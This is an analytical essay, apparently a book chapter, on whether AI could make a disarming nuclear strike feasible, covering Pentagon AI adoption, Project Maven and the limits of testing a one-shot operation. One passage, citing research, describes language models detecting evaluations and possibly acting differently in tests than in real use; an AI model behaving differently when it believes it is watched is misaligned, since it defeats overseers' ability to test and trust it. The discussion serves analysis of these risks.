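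Incompatible formats are easier to fix than data owners' reluctance to share. In May 2021 the Pentagon told its components to catalogue their data so that others could find and use it. They were still getting orders about it in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) gave them 30 days to hand over their current catalogues. It also required anyone who refused a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within a week.

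A military also needs computers that are cleared to hold classified data. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Next, an official has to approve the software for the network it will run on. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, shows how long this step can take. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that rival models would soon follow. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT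 today*). That was nearly nine months after the portal opened, and immature technology explains little of the delay, because ChatGPT was already a finished product when the wait began. The approval covers only unclassified work, such as filling out travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Funding also takes time. A tool lacks stable funding until it becomes a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Orders to make Maven a program of record came in March 2026, about nine years after the project began.

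A commander then needs doctrine that sets out who checks the machine's output and who may act on it, and staff who know when to distrust it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how people often trust a technology too much early in its life and may trust it too little later, after disappointments. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. In a survey from about a decade ago, by contrast, soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Training has to correct both errors, and the right amount of trust changes whenever the model changes.

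Militaries can work on several of these steps at once, so the total delay isn't simply the sum of the individual delays. But a system doesn't enter use until it has passed every step, so the slowest one determines when that happens.

### Adoption capacity, and what AI makes more valuable

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, offered a general theory of why some militaries adopt new technology better than others. The theory centres on a state's adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility it needs to turn a new technology into a working capability. The financial side depends on what each unit costs and whether the military can borrow from civilian industry. The organisational side is harder to measure. Horowitz looks at how much a military spends on experiments, how broadly it defines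 its main task, and how long it has gone without a major upheaval, because old organisations accumulate people who can block change.

The theory predicts that if an innovation is expensive but fits existing routines, rich states will adopt it and the balance of power will change little. If it requires drastic reorganisation, an established power may fall behind a newcomer with less to dismantle. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan did more to build their fleets around it.

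A military can rent a frontier AI model for far less than it costs to develop one, so for most uses the main constraint is organisational. In his 2026 article, Horowitz calls leadership in the technology itself "less than half the battle". A disarming strike would be demanding both organisationally and technologically, since the attacker would also have to buy satellites, interceptors and submarine hunters on a scale that no civilian market would pay for.

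In *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain part of the organisational work involved. They treat AI as a way to make prediction cheaper, and define prediction as filling in missing information from available information. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and human judgement about which outcomes matter and what to do about them.

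They argue that how far a military task can be automated depends on whether the data are plentiful and reliable, and whether people can say clearly in advance what they want. When both conditions hold, as in much of logistics, automation works well. When the data are good but the goals are hard to specify, machines can inform people but should not replace them. When the goals are clear but the data are bad, a military is tempted into premature automation, in which a machine does the wrong thing with high confidence. When neither condition holds, people have to decide much as they always have.

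Finding a rival's hidden launchers has a clear goal but bad data, because the rival is working to spoil the data. Deciding whether to attack based on the result requires very difficult judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and their description of AI as a prediction machine now looks narrow. Current models also write software, draft plans and weigh options, which may reduce the human labour that integration requires. But these abilities don't provide data on a launcher that no sensor has detected, or settle how many of its own cities a country should risk.

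### Project Maven, from drone video to every command

Maven shows both how slow adoption can be and how quickly it can go once it takes hold.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. In 2022 the Pentagon decided to divide the programme between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and the Chief Digital and AI Office. Congress held up the move, according to an official cited in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). So for several years, one office paid for the licences and ran the text tools while another produced the image-recognition models.

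Even so, the software improved a great deal. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts many feeds on one map, marks possible targets, suggests weapons and passes on the order to strike. CSIS reports that the version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). In September the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A month later the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US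 Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

The nine years between Maven's launch and its permanent status overstate the institutional delay, because image recognition was much worse in 2017 than it is now and soldiers were using versions of Maven long before it had a permanent place in the budget. Still, few programmes have had such favourable conditions. Maven had a willing contractor, eager users and, for most of that time, no rival state seriously trying to fool it.

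Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's March 2026 order gave officials until the end of September to complete almost two dozen tasks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The AI office would take over running Maven from the imagery agency, the Pentagon's research office would take over its security approvals, and all its contracts would move to an existing Army agreement. A former senior defence official told the outlet that such a rush had probably left "a lot of flaws" in the system's security.

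In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name reflects no technical milestone. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not say, when asked in November, who was now in charge of Maven. An anonymous source said the programme's director had left the post and several other senior jobs were vacant.

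### Orders to go faster

In his strategy of January 2026, Hegseth tries to end most of these delays by order. The strategy requires the AI office to get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists security approvals, testing and contracting among the "blockers", and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

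The board can't waive requirements that Congress has written into law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for Pentagon programme managers, discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding requirements in the defence authorisation act for 2026. ChatGPT's late arrival suggests that the rule was not yet working as intended in its first eight months, although bringing in a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing supplier's model. The next model from the same company may well arrive faster.

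People use the tools once they have them. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that this many people used the portal in one week of September 2026, out of about 3 million who could log in. That is a lot for a portal less than a year old. About half a million were "power users", according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. These figures measure the use of a chatbot for office work, which has little to do with joining up weapons and sensors.

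Progress on that harder task has been slower. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link the sensors and command systems of all the services, and later those of its allies, under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and had not set out how to track progress towards concrete goals. According to CSIS, the auditors also found duplicated work, restrictive data rules and little awareness of lessons from earlier experiments.

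### When a supplier objects

The American military buys its best models from private companies, which may object to how the military uses them. Google's departure in 2018 was an early case. A larger dispute began in February 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated a 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted it to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their defence work, and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it.

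The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's action to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

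Such a dispute can delay a government more easily than stop it. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply models for classified networks, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not simply switch on a replacement, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Katsas's reasoning also points to a problem that matters more for a disarming strike than for daily operations. If a model declines a task during a long campaign, the staff can work around it. But in a disarming strike everything must work within a few minutes, so a planner would need to know beforehand that no model in the chain would refuse, and even the suppliers cannot always predict whether a model will refuse.

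### Doesn't war speed things up?

Mazol told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January, before the American war with Iran, and more than 100,000 since. Commands that had seen it work wanted it at once.

Maven's user counts don't show that fighting caused a surge. Maven reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. The number grew to 50,000 in eight months, doubling about every six months, and then to 100,000 in the next eight, a slower rate. The war period added more users, but the rate of growth was no faster than in the months before. These counts are rough, and growth might have slowed a good deal more without the war.

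Militaries can remain cautious even in wartime. Horowitz points to the American Civil War, when breech-loading rifles were already a mature technology. Leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred familiar muzzle-loaders for their soldiers, and the army probably fought worse as a result.

A better example for the objection comes from the early nuclear age. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and by 1960 the United States had put its first intercontinental missiles on alert and sent its first missile submarines on patrol. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the Secretary of Defense also set up a joint Air Force and Navy staff that year to plan nuclear war, and how it produced the first integrated plan by the end of the year. The two services were rivals, but they cooperated on nuclear targeting within months because leaders were frightened and had enough money.

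So bureaucratic delay is not necessarily a fixed number of years. But the planners of 1960 had an easier standard to meet, since a plan to devastate the Soviet Union could succeed even if many of its weapons failed. Much of the time that a government can save by decree also comes from cutting testing and security review. That may be worth doing for a chatbot but not for a disarming strike, because any fault that the skipped checks might have found would still be there.

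### China and Russia

Outsiders can see much less of what China and Russia are doing. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and its leaders take military AI seriously. China has some of the same organisational troubles as the United States. At the end of 2015 it created a Strategic Support Force to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare, then broke it up in 2024. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts worried about data, networks and testing.

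Russia has shown more interest than the United States in nuclear weapons without crews. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now named Poseidon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States considered an uncrewed nuclear option for its new B-21 bomber and decided against it. Horowitz thinks that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability, or in their conventional forces, will take more risks with automation. He also suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own officers, may like AI because it could centralise control. The same distrust might make them reluctant to let their military and intelligence services share information with each other.

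None of this suggests that either country is close to integrating AI well enough to disarm the United States. Russia's uncrewed weapons are instead meant to ensure retaliation, and a state can add one without integrating the rest of its armed forces.

Slow adoption can hurt the defender too. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the United States would still be deploying Columbia-class submarines designed on the assumption of slower progress. This is alarming if the attacker can use the new science as it appears. But the attacker would first have to get the new sensors to sea, which depends on its own shipyards, budgets and training schools. Many of the defender's replies, such as adding decoys or changing patrol areas, take less time than that.

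### Five organisations that would have to act as one

Maven mostly connects intelligence to conventional weapons. A disarming strike would have to connect intelligence agencies, nuclear forces, submarine hunters, cyber units and missile defence. In the United States these answer to different commanders and keep secrets from one another. A spy or a way into an enemy network is valuable only while the enemy doesn't know about it, so whoever has one tells as few people as possible. Even Hegseth's order on sharing data applies only to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines.

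Five organisations form ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 80% chance of exchanging data reliably by some date, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 11%. A determined president could press for progress on all ten at once, and not every pair needs a close connection, but one slow organisation could still delay the whole plan.

The order to fire, and the latest position of each target, would also have to travel through the attacker's own NC3. That system is vast and partly very old. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering" number of other networks that feed into it or could do so. Hays counts hundreds of interconnected components, many of them analogue and only now being converted to digital. In 2018 the Pentagon put the head of Strategic Command, which runs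 the nuclear forces, in charge of the whole enterprise, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations.

Some of the division is deliberate. During the Cold War the United States made one command responsible for detecting an attack and another for responding to it, to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. It also began requiring two different kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a radar, to confirm a warning. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false reports of a Soviet attack and put American nuclear forces on heightened alert.

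A plan for a disarming strike on mobile launchers would create pressure for a fast connection between the systems that find the launchers and those that fire the warheads. Anyone who proposed such a connection would be asking the nuclear establishment to weaken barriers it built to prevent an accidental war, and its officers could reasonably resist for years.

### Does success in conventional targeting carry over?

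Some of the experience gained with conventional weapons should carry over to nuclear missions. The early steps of a kill chain are much the same whether the target is a conventional rocket launcher or a nuclear one, and it helps that 100,000 people know how to use Maven. The command that defends North America already uses it, and told DefenseScoop that the programme's new status would help to expand AI-enabled command and control there. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* found contractors advertising for AI engineers to work at Strategic Command, along with an expert to help model its plans and decisions. The article is a polemic, and job advertisements are better evidence of ambition than of a working system, but they do suggest that the nuclear forces intend to use AI too.

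There is little public evidence that militaries have got far. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that the command needed data scientists and advanced platforms that work across several levels of classification. Six months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026), Peters was still urging the Pentagon to use AI to predict how China would respond to American strikes. This suggests he did not think the practice was routine, though secret programmes could be further along.

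The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Those promises would do little to prevent a disarming strike, because they concern the decision to launch. An attacker would need AI mainly to find and track the targets, and no government has promised not to use it for that.

The experience that makes officers trust a system will be much harder to transfer. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or more than 340 a day. He also described operational staff taking the process apart and rebuilding it to work better. At that pace, people soon learn when to believe the software, and one day's mistakes can improve the next day's work. The planners of a disarming strike could borrow Maven's software and many of its users, but they could not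 get that kind of practice, because the strike would happen only once.

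## How do you test an operation that can be carried out only once?

A president considering a disarming strike would want evidence that it would work. For most military operations, the best evidence comes from similar operations in the past. Nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power, so planners would have to rely on weaker evidence.

### Four kinds of evidence

Component tests examine one part of the operation at a time, such as a rocket engine, a sensor or a piece of software. Engineers can repeat them cheaply and measure the results closely. These tests show whether a part works under the test conditions, but not how the parts affect one another.

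Partial exercises test several parts together, along with the people who operate them. For example, *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes how the United States tested its missiles. The Air Force picked a missile at random from its operational force and told the crew to bring it to alert in its silo. If that worked, engineers moved the missile to a range in California and replaced its warheads with instruments, and a randomly chosen crew fired it at a lagoon in the Pacific. This tests much more than running an engine on a stand does, but the missile doesn't launch from its own silo, and the crew knows that it isn't starting a war.

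Simulations can run the whole operation thousands of times before it happens, in any combination of circumstances, but they are limited by the test results and assumptions that go into them. Safeguard, the American missile defence system of the 1970s, was so complex that its evaluators relied heavily on simulation, according to *Safeguard System Evaluation*, and used tests at a Pacific island and other sites to check the simulations. They could check whether a simulated interceptor flew like a real one, but had no comparable way to check whether the system's own nuclear explosions would blind its radars, because a 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) recounts that Bell Labs, the main contractor, came to believe that Safeguard could not do its job. In October 1975, just after the system became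 operational, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down.

A full rehearsal tests every part of an operation together, against a target that behaves as it will in the real attack. Commandos can rehearse a raid in a copy of the house, but Russia's nuclear forces are spread across a continent and two oceans and keep moving, so nobody can build a copy of them. Only the attack itself would test the plan against the rival's real launchers, submarines and officers. A failed attempt would not serve as practice for the next one, because the rival would change its defences afterwards.

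### How many successes would be enough?

Suppose a component has worked *n* times without a single failure. How unreliable could it still be?

If a system has a probability *f* of failing each trial and the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%, which gives an *f* of about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

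By this rule, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a part works 99% of the time, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. If one trial fails, the 300 rises to about 470. For a 99% chance of complete success, each link in the seven-link kill chain could fail only once in about 70,000 attempts. Showing that would take about 210,000 trials of each link without a failure.

Real test programmes are much smaller. Bunn and Tsipis report that a new American missile typically got 25 to 30 flight tests at first and then five to ten a year. Thirty perfect flights would show only that the failure rate was probably below 10%. Missiles often cost more than $10 million each in 1983, so 300 flights would have cost over $3 billion. Testing 3,000 would have used three times as many missiles as the entire Minuteman force had.

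Missile defence is even harder to test. Spinardi put the cost of a flight test at around $100 million in 2009, and quoted the Pentagon's own test director calling it "impractical" to run fully realistic tests across the range of possible attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency’s 'Endgame Success' Argument* counted 11 successes in 27 early tests of systems meant to hit warheads in mid-flight. It added that the tests were so artificial that even a perfect score would have been little evidence of how the systems would perform in real conditions.

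Counting successes understates what engineers know. They fill a test missile with instruments and spend months analysing the data, so they learn how close each part came to failing as well as whether it failed. If a bolt survives ten times its expected load, they can learn a lot from that one trial. A state that understands its own missiles well doesn't need 3,000 flights to trust them.

But the rule is too generous in another way, because it assumes that trials resemble war. If parts fail three times as often in war as on the test range, 300 clean trials show 97% reliability rather than 99%. Nobody knows the right multiplier before the war starts. Range trials also can't measure how often jamming, decoys or an officer who hesitates to kill millions of people would cause a failure, because none of these is present on the range.

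Designers also find their mistakes in early tests. A new warhead for the Minuteman III was considerably weaker than predicted in its first three test explosions and reached full power in the fourth, after its designers had modified it. The US Army's first experimental interceptor designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it missed on its first three flights and hit on its fourth and last, in June 1984. Both programmes count as successes, but each needed four attempts, and planners of a disarming strike would have only one.

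### How an attack looks to the attacker

In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system for its missiles, and many Americans came to fear a "window of vulnerability" in which Moscow could destroy their land-based missiles. Two warheads aimed at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would destroy nearly 90% of them if every missile worked.

Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that such calculations are cautious when a defender relies on them but reckless when an attacker does. They first assumed that a quarter of the Soviet missiles would malfunction, which lowered the figure to 72%, about what the American Joint Chiefs of Staff expected. Then they asked what would happen if other quantities were somewhat worse than the Soviet planners had assumed, each by an amount that peacetime testing could not rule out.

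| What turns out worse than the planners assumed | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Accuracy is 10% worse | 66% |
| Reliability is 10% worse | 67% |
| Explosive force is effectively 25% weaker | 66% |
| The silos are 20% stronger | 68% |
| The first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65% |
| All of these | 45% |

All of these are unlikely to happen together. But planners who promised their leaders 72% would have to admit that 45% was possible. That would leave 550 American missiles in their silos, along with the submarines and bombers. The 45% also doesn't account for missiles that the Americans might launch between the two waves.

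The strength of the silos may have been the largest uncertainty, because an attacker cannot test its enemy's silos. Even the Americans weren't sure how strong their own were. No silo had ever been exposed to a nuclear explosion, so engineers relied on theory and on tests of scale models with chemical explosives. There was little nuclear test data for pressures above 200 pounds per square inch, and the silos were meant to withstand 2,000. The combined effect of many explosions was even harder to predict. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls it "suspect" to simulate thousands of detonations by extrapolating from single ones.

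Errors that vary from one warhead to the next average out in a large attack, but a common-cause failure can affect all the warheads at once. For that kind of failure, even an attack with 2,000 warheads is a single trial. Testing has the same problem, because a fault in the test's design affects all 300 trials.

These percentages describe Soviet missiles of the early 1980s. Lieber and Press's figures for 2017 show how much accuracy has improved since then. A planner today would worry less about most of the rows in the table, but would still find it hard to measure a rival's defences without attacking them.

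### The argument over the test range

American test missiles flew west from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war with the Soviet Union they would have flown north, over the Arctic. From the 1970s on, officials, engineers and critics argued about whether the difference in route mattered.

The difference in route could matter because gravity varies slightly from place to place. A missile of that period steered by measuring its own acceleration, but an accelerometer cannot measure the pull of gravity on a falling object, which is why one in a falling lift reads zero. The guidance computer therefore needed a mathematical map of the Earth's gravity, and a test flight across the Pacific would not reveal errors in the map over the Arctic. The weather also differed, since the air over the target lagoon is among the calmest in the world. Soviet planners had a similar problem, because most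 of their test flights covered 6,500 kilometres and many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000.

James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, shared these doubts. In March 1974 he told Congress that nobody could know "what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world", according to the US Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. Critics of new missile programmes took up the argument. A 1980 piece in The New York Review of Books criticised the Carter administration for accepting that US missile silos were vulnerable, and complained that talk of precision made nuclear war sound "comfortably exact and controlled".

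Defenders of the tests replied that engineers could correct for the differences by mapping gravity from satellites and adjusting the predictions for each route. This was a good answer, but only for gravity. By Bunn and Tsipis's own calculation, a shared error of less than about 100 metres would have made almost no difference to an attack on those silos, because a half-megaton warhead would destroy one from 300 metres away. The critics had shown that wartime accuracy was unknown, but not that it was poor.

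The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote the best-known history of this dispute, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Everyone accepted the recorded landing points of the test missiles, but people disagreed about whether a flight to the Marshall Islands was enough like a flight to Siberia, a question that could not be resolved by measurements in the Marshall Islands. MacKenzie found that the most confident people were those loyal to the programmes but a step or two away from the technical work. The people who built and tested guidance systems knew their weaknesses and were fairly cautious, while opponents of the programmes were very doubtful. He called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty is lowest in the group between the builders and the opponents.

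American intelligence analysts put the typical miss of the newest Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, but *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) found that it was about 400 metres in Soviet flight tests. Using that figure instead of the 250 metres that Bunn and Tsipis assumed lowers the share of silos destroyed in their formula from 72% to 43%. This one error reduces the result as much as their entire list of misfortunes. The Soviet Union knew how its own missiles performed, so it would not have made this error. But an attacker has to estimate its rival's capabilities as American analysts did, from a distance and despite the rival's efforts to keep them secret.

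### Testing software on people who are hiding

AI that looks for mobile launchers or submarines has to work against people who want it to fail, and the attacker has very little material to test it on. A gravity map may also be wrong, but not because an opponent is interfering with what it measures.

Testers can score the software only on pictures for which they already know the right answer. They can photograph their own trucks or mock-ups of the rival's, but this mostly measures how well the software finds trucks that the testers hid themselves. Confirmed pictures of the rival's launchers in their real hiding places are rare. Repeated pictures of the same launcher are not independent trials, so testers cannot get the 300 trials they statistically need from a rival with only 100 launchers.

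Missed launchers are the hardest to count because they aren't on anybody's list. Biologists have the same problem counting fish in a lake, and solve it by comparing two separate catches. Suppose satellites find 80 launchers and spies find 50, and 40 are on both lists. The satellites have found 40 of the spies' 50, or 80%, which suggests that they have found 80% of all the launchers and that there are 100 in total. But if another 20 launchers never leave their tunnels and neither method can detect them, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 100, although the rival has 120.

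Software can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. In a 2021 talk discussed in flyingpenguin's *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test*, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising targets. It did well on pictures of a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it pictures of several missiles from nearly overhead, taken by a different sensor, it was right only about 25% of the time, while estimating its own accuracy at about 90%. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, and a change of angle would probably reduce the accuracy of today's systems much less. But the program failed because it was used under different conditions from those it had been tested in, and an attacker cannot avoid that if the rival chooses the conditions.

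A rival can mislead the software in many ways. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A state can also reserve some hiding places for a crisis, so that software trained on years of peacetime observation learns the wrong patterns. That would matter less in a surprise attack outside a crisis, when the launchers would still be in their usual places, but that is also when the attacker has the least reason to strike out of fear.

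Every change also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Andrew Fishberg's chapter in *On The Horizon* (Horschig, 2025), a collection of CSIS papers, illustrates this with self-driving cars. Human drivers have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour, so proving by testing alone that a car is 1,000 times safer would take a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years. Any modification to the car would restart the count. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models, a planner who needed 3,000 clean trials would struggle to finish them before the next model arrived. Keeping an older model would preserve the evidence but give up some of the lead in AI on which the plan depends.

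Language models, which would probably help to plan and coordinate the strike, may also behave differently in tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use far better than chance. A model with access to the news can tell that no war is going on. It might carry out every step in an exercise but refuse in the real strike, or stop to ask for confirmation when there is no time to give it. To make an exercise look real, testers would have to feed false information into their own command system about whether a nuclear war had begun.

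New Lines Institute (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of machine learning, because models keep improving on benchmarks without matching gains in guarantees about real-world performance. It concluded in March 2026 that the best systems were not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use, where people expect the reliability of aircraft and nuclear power stations. Models have become more capable since then, but a higher average score doesn't measure how often a model makes rare mistakes, which would decide the outcome here.

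### Attacks on networks

Cyberattacks on a rival's command system are in one way easier to test than missiles, because rerunning software costs almost nothing and 3,000 trials might take an afternoon. But attackers have to run the trials on a copy of the network, since testing on the real one could reveal the attack, and the copy includes only what they know about the original.

In *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age*, Geist (2015) argues that modeling errors matter more for attacks on networks than for attacks on silos. Cold War analysts could estimate a warhead's effect on a silo with a slide rule, and a moderate error in its explosive force usually changed the answer moderately. The effect of a cyberattack depends on which machines rely on which others, so one mistake about a connection can mean that an attack expected to stop dozens of systems stops none. Geist says a model of a cyberattack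 has no predictive value without good intelligence on both the connections and the weak points. That intelligence also goes out of date, because a routine software update may remove a weakness overnight. He suggests that defenders add decoy systems and keep changing the real ones, which would make an accurate copy of the network even harder to build.

The usual precedent for replica testing is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. According to press reports, the United States and Israel first tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. Some of these reportedly came from Libya, which had bought the design from the same smuggling network as Iran and handed over its equipment when it gave up its nuclear programme. The attackers also had time to watch how the plant was doing and release improved versions.

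Even so, outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Natanz went on enriching uranium. That is a respectable result for sabotage, but a disarming strike that disabled only a ninth of its targets would be a disaster for the attacker. The software also spread well beyond Iran, which Geist cites as evidence that a powerful cyber weapon is difficult to confine to its intended target. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to hand over spare parts of its command network the way Libya handed over centrifuges.

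The attacker would also have to trust its own networks. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that as AI gets better at breaking into military systems, commanders on both sides will be less sure that their own systems are free of intruders. They may not know whether a failure in an exercise came from a fault or an intruder, and even a successful exercise wouldn't rule out a waiting intruder. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be a mild force for peace if the two sides are about equally good at breaking in. If one side could find and remove every intruder while blinding the other, it might gain a large advantage, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

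### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification might rule out rare failures that testing can't find. It uses a mathematical model of a system to prove that the system will always meet a stated requirement. Fishberg compares it to bridge design. Engineers calculate from the known properties of steel and concrete that a bridge will hold a certain load, instead of piling on trucks until it falls down. They then inspect the finished bridge to make sure that it matches the calculation.

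A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that no tester would think of. Fishberg says engineers can now prove some things about suitable AI systems, for example that steering software will always keep a car three metres from a pedestrian, given well-defined assumptions about the car's sensors. If a sensor breaks, they can check that the new one meets those assumptions instead of repeating the whole test programme. An attacker could use the same methods to show that its launch software will never send two warheads to one target by mistake, or that a message will arrive within a certain time if a given number of links survive.

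Fishberg also cautions that a proof is only as good as the model and the requirements behind it, and that somebody has to be able to write those requirements down. For a disarming strike, the central requirement is that the software finds every real launcher. Nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a hidden Chinese launcher looks like to a satellite, and China could change that appearance at short notice with a new kind of net. A proof cannot show that there are 100 launchers rather than 104. Fishberg doubts that language models can have strong guarantees for open-ended tasks such as summarising intelligence or recommending a strategy, because there is no agreed formula for a fair summary.

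AI that is good at mathematics should make proofs much easier to produce, but that may help the defender more than the attacker. Geist describes a small drone that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA built using proof-based methods. A team of hackers had its complete source code for six weeks and could not find a way in. A state can use these methods on its own command system because it has the real software and can rewrite any part that is hard to verify. An attacker would need to prove something about a system it has never fully seen.

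### Would a better simulation settle it?

The most ambitious reply is that much better AI would build simulations good enough to replace a rehearsal. Fearon accepts that AI might improve simulations, but argues that nobody would be able to tell whether it had. Any simulation of a disarming strike rests on many assumptions and simplifications, and there are no real cases to compare it with, so an improved forecast and a badly misleading one could look the same.

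Simulations have succeeded where they could be checked against real events, which supports his view. Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. After the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories vouched for the arsenal partly with simulations, which they could check against more than 1,000 past explosions.

Still, much of the kill chain consists of physics that a state can check at home. Suppose an AI system predicts that a launcher under a certain kind of netting will show up on a certain kind of radar. Engineers can test this by putting a truck under that netting and pointing that radar at it. If the system makes hundreds of surprising predictions like this and they all come true, its users have good reason to trust its predictions about radar and netting over their own.

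Simulation alone cannot test the part of the operation that depends on the rival. Two simulations could both match every test anyone has run. In one, the rival has only the launchers on the attacker's list, and the strike destroys them all. In the other, the rival has nine more in a tunnel, and their crews have orders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. More computing power would not show which simulation is right, because they differ only on facts the attacker doesn't have. A good spy might supply those facts, if the attacker could be sure the spy was reliable.

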